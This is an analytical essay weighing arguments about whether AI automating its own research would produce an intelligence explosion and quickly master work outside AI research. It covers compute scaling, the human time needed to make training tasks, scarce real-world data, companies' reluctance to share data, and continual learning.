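Forethought cites Epoch AI's estimates of *r* for several kinds of software. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for four other fields, including chess programs, fall between 0.8 and 3.5. These estimates use the number of researchers as a rough measure of research effort. After allowing for kinds of progress that the estimates leave out, Forethought guesses that *r* is about 1 to 4. It then lowers this to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power, which an explosion on fixed hardware would lack. Some values in that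 range would lead to an explosion and others to a fizzle.

Part of the reduction comes from methods that work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which mixture of experts, a design where each token uses only part of the model, makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Past efficiency gains include such benefits, which come partly from larger training runs, but training runs would stop growing during an explosion on fixed hardware.

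In September, Davidson wrote that software progress might be only half as fast without growing training runs. That would halve *r*, and he thought it could very plausibly block an explosion. He counts this as a shortage of computing power rather than data, but it could matter far more than the data-related slowdowns he describes. In the invented example, each step takes 0.7 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an *r* of about 2.06 if each step is one doubling. With half that *r*, each step takes 0.98 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes about 600 months instead of 40. The constant slowdown from data added only 20 months.

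By November, Davidson thought the effect was probably small. He guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so this growth can explain only a little of the measured gain. A comparison across a decade, such as the one between LSTMs and transformers, includes much more growth in scale. His answer depends on how companies measure progress, which outsiders don't know, and he asks the companies to publish the data.

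Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises the problem that methods like the transformer show their advantages only at large scale, while each automated researcher might have only a small budget for experiments. A laboratory could therefore reject a similarly useful method because it did badly in a small test.

There are two arguments against this. First, more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson gave this as one reason for rejecting the wider objection about computing power, though he called that note rough and was less confident in its conclusions. Second, the 2025 model accounts for the months it takes to train each new generation. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a laboratory can train a model with ten times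 as much effective computing in a third of the time.

With *r* this uncertain, forecasts differ widely. Ege Erdil of Mechanize gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

### Weak points that hold back the rest

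Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects progress to be closer to linear than explosive. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he argues that models already help improve their successors, but that much of the benefit is lost. He gives three reasons.

Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures. Lambert thinks more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging other abilities. Automated searches for better model designs never changed his job, although people expected them to transform the field when he was a doctoral student.

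He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. Similar models have similar ideas, and some work has to happen in sequence. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, describes the limit:

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Here *s* is the share of the work that can't be divided among agents, and *n* is the number of agents. If *s* is 10%, ten agents make the work 5.3 times as fast, 100 agents make it 9.2 times as fast, and 10,000 agents make it just under 10 times as fast. Lambert doubts that many people could think up 300 useful tasks for agents every day, and he expects models to have the same problem.

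His third reason is organisational. Research computing costs billions of dollars, and people will continue to decide who gets it.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is evidence against linear progress so far. But Lambert predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, as laboratories applied AI to the easiest parts of their work. One doubling fits his view, though several more in quick succession would be hard to reconcile with it. His expectation that agents won't find new paradigms also looks less likely to hold since the autumn's mathematical proofs, but agents have yet to show similar originality in AI research.

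Three other people who train models see similar obstacles but expect faster progress. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked them what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence hadn't arrived by 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that research gets held up wherever models are weakest, such as in judgement or in checking their own work. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. People greet each new model as a breakthrough, then after about a month notice where it is stupid. Schulman thinks this cycle may repeat more often than people expect.

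He also told Patel that deciding what people want from a model could be the last part of the work left to humans. Developers need large post-training teams because people must judge how a model should behave in many different situations. Even so, Schulman thought AI could surpass top experts at all computer-based intellectual work in as little as three or four years, 张 reports. All three guests found it credible that AI researchers would become ten times as productive within two years.

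O'Neill's doubts are about the choice of goals. Agents can optimise a known target, but the decision to train GPT by predicting text didn't come from optimising anything. Many researchers at the time were trying to reach intelligence through games. If progress requires another such change of direction, and current models can't make it, AI research could stop speeding itself up however much data the models have.

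Millidge's answer to the 2036 question is the most relevant to human data. He imagined AI that becomes extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but never generalises far beyond it. He considers this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation. If it did happen, people would have to prepare tasks for each new research skill, and Davidson's argument would no longer apply. His argument covers factors that multiply the length of every step, but preparing the tasks would take people some minimum time, however short the rest of the step became.

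In the invented example, suppose that people need at least six months to prepare the tasks for each step. The first two steps then take 12 and 8.4 months, and every later step takes 6. The first ten steps take about 68 months, compared with 39 without the minimum, and the next ten take 60 months instead of about one. Progress continues in a straight line, as Lambert expects, at a pace limited by how quickly people can make the tasks. To avoid this, AI systems would have to take over making tasks and graders for new research skills before the steps shrank to six months.

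## Would an automated laboratory master work outside its own field?

An AI system that speeds up AI research has shown only that it is good at AI research. Many forecasts assume that a laboratory could automate its own work inside a data centre and soon afterwards produce AI able to run a large company or cure Alzheimer's disease. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the think tank GovAI, doesn't expect this. Tom Davidson expects it, and guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion.

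### Practice that nobody has recorded

Reed (2026) claims in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nobody gets good at most things without practice. He thinks models are so uneven because they are good at whatever they have had the chance to practise. They could pass the bar exam long before they could do a lawyer's job. He cites Mechanize's account of how such practice is created, in which one engineer spends a week fixing one failure seen in a leading model. He sees no reason why automating AI research would make this work unnecessary for every other skill.

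This is generally right, but practice also helps models with tasks they haven't practiced. Training in one simulated computer-parts shop made a model better at grading coursework and managing servers, and four months after Reed's essay, GPT-6 Astra learned unpublished games from scratch. The gains are usually smaller when the new task is less like the practiced ones.

Reed's next premise is that for most work, the training text contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of anyone doing the work. Programming is the main exception, because the code people left online is the work itself. For example, he says Claude writes convincing advice about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, because it learned to produce text that looks like good advice, not strategies that win. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He guesses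 that without the internet, AI's current coding ability would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other occupations are now where coding would have been without it.

Dominion illustrates the difference between describing a task and doing it, but it doesn't illustrate the problem of missing data well, because its rules are exact and a laboratory could have a program play millions of games against itself. The lack of data matters most where nobody can easily produce more.

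Reed thinks better sample efficiency doesn't solve this problem, because a learner that needs a thousandth as much data still can't learn without any. He is fairly confident, for instance, that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

Reed also argues that a laboratory couldn't simulate the missing practice, partly because it couldn't tell whether the practice was working. Maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes its tests, and he expects the same gap wherever a laboratory has only its own tests. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

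Reed's other reason, which he calls more speculative, concerns markets. A company finds out what customers want by offering them something and seeing whether they buy it. Until then the information doesn't exist, so even an extremely intelligent simulator couldn't reproduce it. Reed credits this idea to the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek.

His example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He plays rarely and spends weeks planning each game. About five minutes in, the game no longer follows his plan, and soon the players he meant to ally with are conquering his home system. He expects an AI system that has spent a year improving itself in a data centre to do about as badly when it has to act in the outside world.

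The example shows that planning alone isn't enough, but not how many real games a good learner would need. Three games would take a day and a half, while three thousand played one after another would take more than four years. The number needed depends on sample efficiency, which Reed had treated as irrelevant.

### Trained networks and learning algorithms

In his Forethought essay, Davidson replies by distinguishing a trained network, which is a set of parameters with particular skills, from a learning algorithm, which is the procedure that turns experience into such skills. He agrees that trained networks transfer poorly, but argues that learning algorithms can work in many fields. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, audio and robot control. A physicist can't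 step into a doctor's job, but could have learned medicine with the same brain, which evolved for life on the savanna.

Davidson therefore expects the laboratory to use the network that automates AI research to invent a better learner, rather than expecting that network to know how to do every other job. Human or AI researchers would develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then test how quickly it picks up very different ones, such as *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and government IT systems. They would revise the method until it did well on tasks it wasn't developed for, including a few real-world ones, and only then collect data on real jobs. Davidson thinks this would put the laboratory in a far stronger position than evolution, which involved no testing for transfer to new tasks.

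He sees several ways models could reach human sample efficiency. Training from scratch could improve, although he is unsure that this alone would be enough. Models could learn more from what they read while working, which he thinks would require them to build up internal representations that aren't words. They could also turn a little real data into a lot of practice material. If all of these failed, automated researchers could search for a new paradigm.

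Reed doubts this plan because a laboratory needs a varied set of real problems to test which of two learning algorithms is better.

Both men accept that AI will need real-world data to do real-world jobs. According to Transformer, which interviewed them, the two camps disagree about how much data a good learner would need and how long collecting that data would take. Optimists expect the world to start changing within months of AI automating its own research, while sceptics expect it to take perhaps five years, 20, or longer.

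### Does fast learning carry over?

Davidson's examples show that one algorithm can work in many fields, but not that it learns quickly in each of them. AlphaZero had the exact rules of every game and could play as often as its computers allowed. Transformers need a lot of data whether they are learning text or images. The transformer is also famous partly because it spread to many kinds of data, and designs that worked on only one kind are easy to forget. Human learning is efficient across professions, but evolution tested it on real problems for a very long time, and people have built the professions around what they can learn.

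Research on automated discovery of learning algorithms tests this more directly. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a learning rule that a computer found using mostly very simple environments. Agents trained with this rule later exceeded human performance on 14 Atari video games, which are far more complex. In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind discovered a rule using 57 Atari games and found that it also worked in unfamiliar environments where the agents saw and did quite different things. In both projects, the rule improved as the number of environments used to discover it grew. Reed is therefore right that a laboratory needs varied problems, but simulated problems were varied enough in these projects.

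In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the code of standard learning algorithms. The search scored each rewritten algorithm by how much an agent learned from a fixed amount of practice. Most of the practice tasks involved controlling simulated robots. The researchers then tested four of the resulting algorithms, each on eight movement tasks it hadn't been developed on. Three did better than the baseline on six or seven of the eight. The fourth did better on only two, because it changed its behaviour after fixed numbers of training steps that suited its original task.

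So learning efficiency can carry over, at least from one simulated robot to another. But the improvements are tiny compared with what Davidson needs. The median gain was 2.6% when the search began from strong published implementations, whereas he estimates that current models use at least 100,000 times as many tokens as a person.

Davidson's procedure of developing on some tasks and testing on others already exists on a small scale. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built a system that can generate billions of research tasks. An agent might develop a method for training image classifiers on two collections of pictures, then be scored on a third collection it never saw. The new algorithms often did worse on the hidden data. But when the researchers used a wider range of generated tasks to refine the agent's instructions,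 the agent did better, even in areas of machine learning they had left out.

This makes Davidson's plan look workable for digital tasks. None of these studies tested a learner on work with customers or colleagues, who react to what it does and may take months to show whether they are satisfied. Davidson argues that a method that can bridge the gap between coding and a government IT system can probably bridge another gap. That is plausible, but so far methods have only bridged gaps between tasks that a computer can run and score.

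### Three hundred years in four months

Davidson thinks a laboratory could collect the data quickly if it had an efficient learner. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would produce about 333 years of recorded experience.

Money probably wouldn't prevent this. Recording 1,000 people in each of the roughly 800 American occupations that Foody counts would take 800,000 volunteers. Paying each an extra $10,000 would cost $8 billion, less than Anthropic's expenses in 2025.

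But the 333 years run side by side, and no single recording is longer than four months. An accountant recorded from May to August may never close a year's books, and a manager hired in that period won't yet have turned out to be a good or bad choice. The recordings would also miss many rare events. If events happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of recording none is e^(−333/*T*), where *T* is the average number of working years between them:

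| Event happens once in | Expected examples in 333 years | Chance of recording none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 working years | 33 | Practically zero |
| 100 working years | 3.3 | 4% |
| 1,000 working years | 0.33 | 72% |

People handle such events partly by reasoning from general knowledge, and a good learner might too. But for some jobs, employers hire experts largely to handle rare emergencies.

Reed expects the recordings to be hard to use as well. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated the job and answered the AI's questions, developers would need months of such data to begin training. The first attempt would fail, and developers would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks these problems would add several years. Transformer reports that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods.

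Davidson, though, assumes a learner that can cope with messy data, as an apprentice does, rather than current methods. If the laboratory has built such a learner, many of Reed's delays shrink. Otherwise, four months of recordings won't achieve much. Davidson accepts that learning would be slower for skills specific to one role, where the AI would have to shadow the only person who does the job.

### What took self-driving cars so long

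In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the development of self-driving cars with that of AlphaZero. Both improved through similar loops. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. This took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar loops in other fields where mistakes have serious consequences, and they think many organisations will have to go through them separately because much of their knowledge isn't written down.

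Optimists answer that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so self-driving cars are slow to learn because their learning methods are inefficient, not because driving is inherently hard to learn. They are partly right, but the teenager has also spent about 16 years learning how objects and people move.

Learning to drive is also quicker than showing that a driver is safe. To be 95% confident that a car causes a certain kind of crash less than once in 100 million miles, a developer would have to test it for about 300 million miles without such a crash. A thousand cars driving 300 miles a day would need 1,000 days, however quickly the software had learned. Ten thousand cars would need only 100 days, but few cities would welcome that many before they had been shown to be safe.

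Simulation can help with this. Waymo (2026) uses simulated traffic that reacts to its car's movements, both for reinforcement learning and to expose the car to rare events before they happen on the road. The British company Wayve also trains on simulated driving, but its models "recombine and magnify" real-world data instead of replacing it, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Reed is too pessimistic about simulation in general. In driving, it lets developers get much more use out of real data, but they first had to collect that data on real roads.

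Some work takes years to produce a result. Both sides accept that AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Reed's other example is running a company successfully for decades.

A better learner can learn more while it waits for a final result. In *Thoughts on Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that a model trained only on final outcomes gets roughly one bit of information from an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Animals also learn from what they observe along the way. A sales manager, for example, can learn from customers' reactions before the annual figures arrive. But when early signs don't predict the final result, even the best learner has to wait for it.

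Human experts face the same limit, so an AI system could match experienced managers using existing evidence and still lack the evidence to become far better than them. Reed's argument is a stronger case against rapid superintelligence in such fields than against automating the jobs people do in them now.

### Would companies hand over their data?

Much of the data would have to come from companies that have good reasons to keep it private. A company loses its advantage if its methods end up in a model that its competitors can also use. Companies that sell AI to businesses currently promise never to train on their customers' data, so developers may learn little even when their models are used heavily at work.

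Davidson calls this a bigger uncertainty than the time needed to record the data, but thinks trade would usually overcome it. If the data is worth more to the whole economy than to its owner, an AI company can pay the owner, perhaps in shares, more than the owner's expected future profits. However, a footnote to the Forethought essay shows how such a deal could fail even when it would make everyone richer.

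In the example, Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the sandwich industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company takes $4 of that because it now supplies the scarce ingredient. That leaves at most $1 for the two sellers, who used to earn $2 between them. A deal with all three is also unstable, because at least one company will get $3 or less and could get $4 by holding out. To keep all three in the deal, the AI company would have to pay them $12 out of profits of $9.

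The outcome depends on the numbers. If AI raised profits to $15 and a company that held out could still take only $4, there would be enough money to satisfy everyone. Davidson doesn't know how realistic the example is.

Davidson puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which the AI company trains a model on one firm's data for that firm's use only. The firm keeps its advantage, but the model learns more slowly because nobody pools data across firms. Even these deals could fail if firms don't trust the AI company, if employees resist training their replacements, or if privacy law causes delays. He argues that in a competitive industry, one firm's decision to go ahead would force the others to follow. Hospitals, governments and monopolies face much less of that pressure.

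Reed concludes instead that organisations with data have more power than they realise. An AI company that can't buy the data could run the business itself, taking over one industry after another or building its own factories and recording the workers. He counts this as real-world deployment too, and expects it to be slow and expensive.

### Learning that never finishes

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, objects to the idea of preparing a model in advance. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call the industry's turn to synthetic data "a big mistake".

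Their reason is the "big world hypothesis". Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarises Javed's version: the world is often orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best way to behave even with infinite data. Any simulator is also smaller than the world. An agent has to keep adjusting its approximations to whatever part of the world it is in. In NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton outlines a design in which every component keeps learning and the agent sets its own subtasks.

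Sutton also says that nobody can synthesise data about other people's minds, and that people still have to judge which synthetic data to make (The Next Web, *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…*).

The objection to synthetic data is weakest where answers can be checked. Microsoft trained its model Phi-4 on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a synthetic collection of about 10 trillion. The Next Web describes published research on "model collapse", in which models get worse when trained repeatedly on their own output. Later work found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data, but not when developers add it to their existing human data.

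Sutton's argument about other people's minds is much like Reed's point about markets. If it is right, four months of recordings by 1,000 people could only give an AI system a start in a job, because customers and competitors would keep changing, partly in response to the AI itself. But the big world hypothesis doesn't imply that learning has to be slow. Davidson hopes an automated laboratory would invent something close to an agent that learns continually and efficiently. Sutton hopes to have such an agent within five to ten years, with a trillion parameters and running on 20 watts. He calls the forgetting that repeated updates cause in present models "totally curable", but Oak Lab has not yet shown that its cure works at that size.
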